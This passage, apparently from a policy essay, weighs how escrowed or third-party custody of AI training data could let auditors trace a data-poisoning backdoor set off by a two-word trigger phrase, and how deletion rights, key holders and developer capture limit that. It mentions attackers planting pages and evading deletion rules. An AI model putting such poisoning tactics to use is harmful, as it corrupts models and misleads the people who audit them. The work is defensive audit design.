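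A more serious problem is that the developer could capture the custodian. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A custodian that depends on a developer's goodwill might have to accept similar terms. The owners in the OpenMined trials could also refuse any question.

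Goyal and colleagues also tested how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. These helped most when auditors were measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. But when a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different input, access to the model's internal activity was decisive. They didn't test access to training data, but the same reasoning suggests that a custodian should search the records itself instead of relying on the developer's results.

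Beers and Toner propose legislation that would require companies to cooperate with important research. For custody, such a law could let a regulator appoint the custodian, fund it through a levy on developers and require it to publish every refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that access must be deep enough to assure the public and secure enough to reassure the company. A custodian might meet both conditions if the company could observe its searches but not dismiss it.

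State access is harder to prevent. A searchable archive of what people have written online would interest police and intelligence agencies, and the EDPB lists both among those who may be able to identify people. If no country is home to more than two of an escrow's five key holders, no single government can force the release of a key. A custodian that can read everything lacks this protection, and its best option may be to delete records early and publish the number of government demands it receives.

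More holders make deletion harder to enforce. If one holder in a three-of-five escrow ignores a deletion order, the other four can still make the key unrecoverable by destroying their shares. But three dishonest holders could keep enough shares to rebuild the key, and nobody could prove it. With third-party custody, a single forgotten copy is enough to keep the records readable. This favors using one custodian instead of several and keeping the records encrypted except during a search.

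### R in escrow and in custody

Suppose the developer finishes training in spring 2025, seals its dataset in escrow and deletes its readable copy. In May, the person named in R asks for erasure on valid grounds, and the holders destroy R's key. A year later, a laboratory reproduces the backdoor, which triggers a release.

The auditor has only the two-word trigger phrase and doesn't know which documents to open, so three holders each have to send about 32 gigabytes of shares to a secure computer, which decrypts and searches everything left in the deposit. One processor core could scan the text in a little over an hour. The search finds the attacker's other 249 pages if they are still there, but R stays unreadable. Only those pages need to leave the secure computer.

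If the auditor first learns that the attacker used the gardening forum in November 2024, the holders can open only the roughly 3,300 pages from that forum and month. This is much less intrusive, but if R was the only planted page among them, the search will find nothing.

Escrow therefore doesn't preserve R. Its main benefit is that the other 249 pages still exist, since a developer without secure storage might have deleted the whole dataset after training.

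A custodian that works for the developer must also erase R in response to the request. But it can search the records at any time, so it has a better chance of finding R first. If its routine scans found the attacker's phrase before the developer had to decide on the request, the developer would have a specific reason to keep R. An independent custodian could run the same scans, but would first need a legal basis for holding the readable text.

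Only a new law could reliably preserve R if nobody suspects it in time. Legislators could require a public custodian to keep every page that people ask developers to erase, under seal, for perhaps two years. The collection would be small. The imaginary developer erased only 3,955 pages on request in its first year, few enough to search in less than a second. But the collection would consist of the pages that people most wanted to disappear, including Jane Roe's post about her diabetes.

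The law could exclude health data, so that the custodian would have to delete P but could keep R. An attacker who knew this rule could then force the custodian to delete planted pages just by mentioning an illness on each one.
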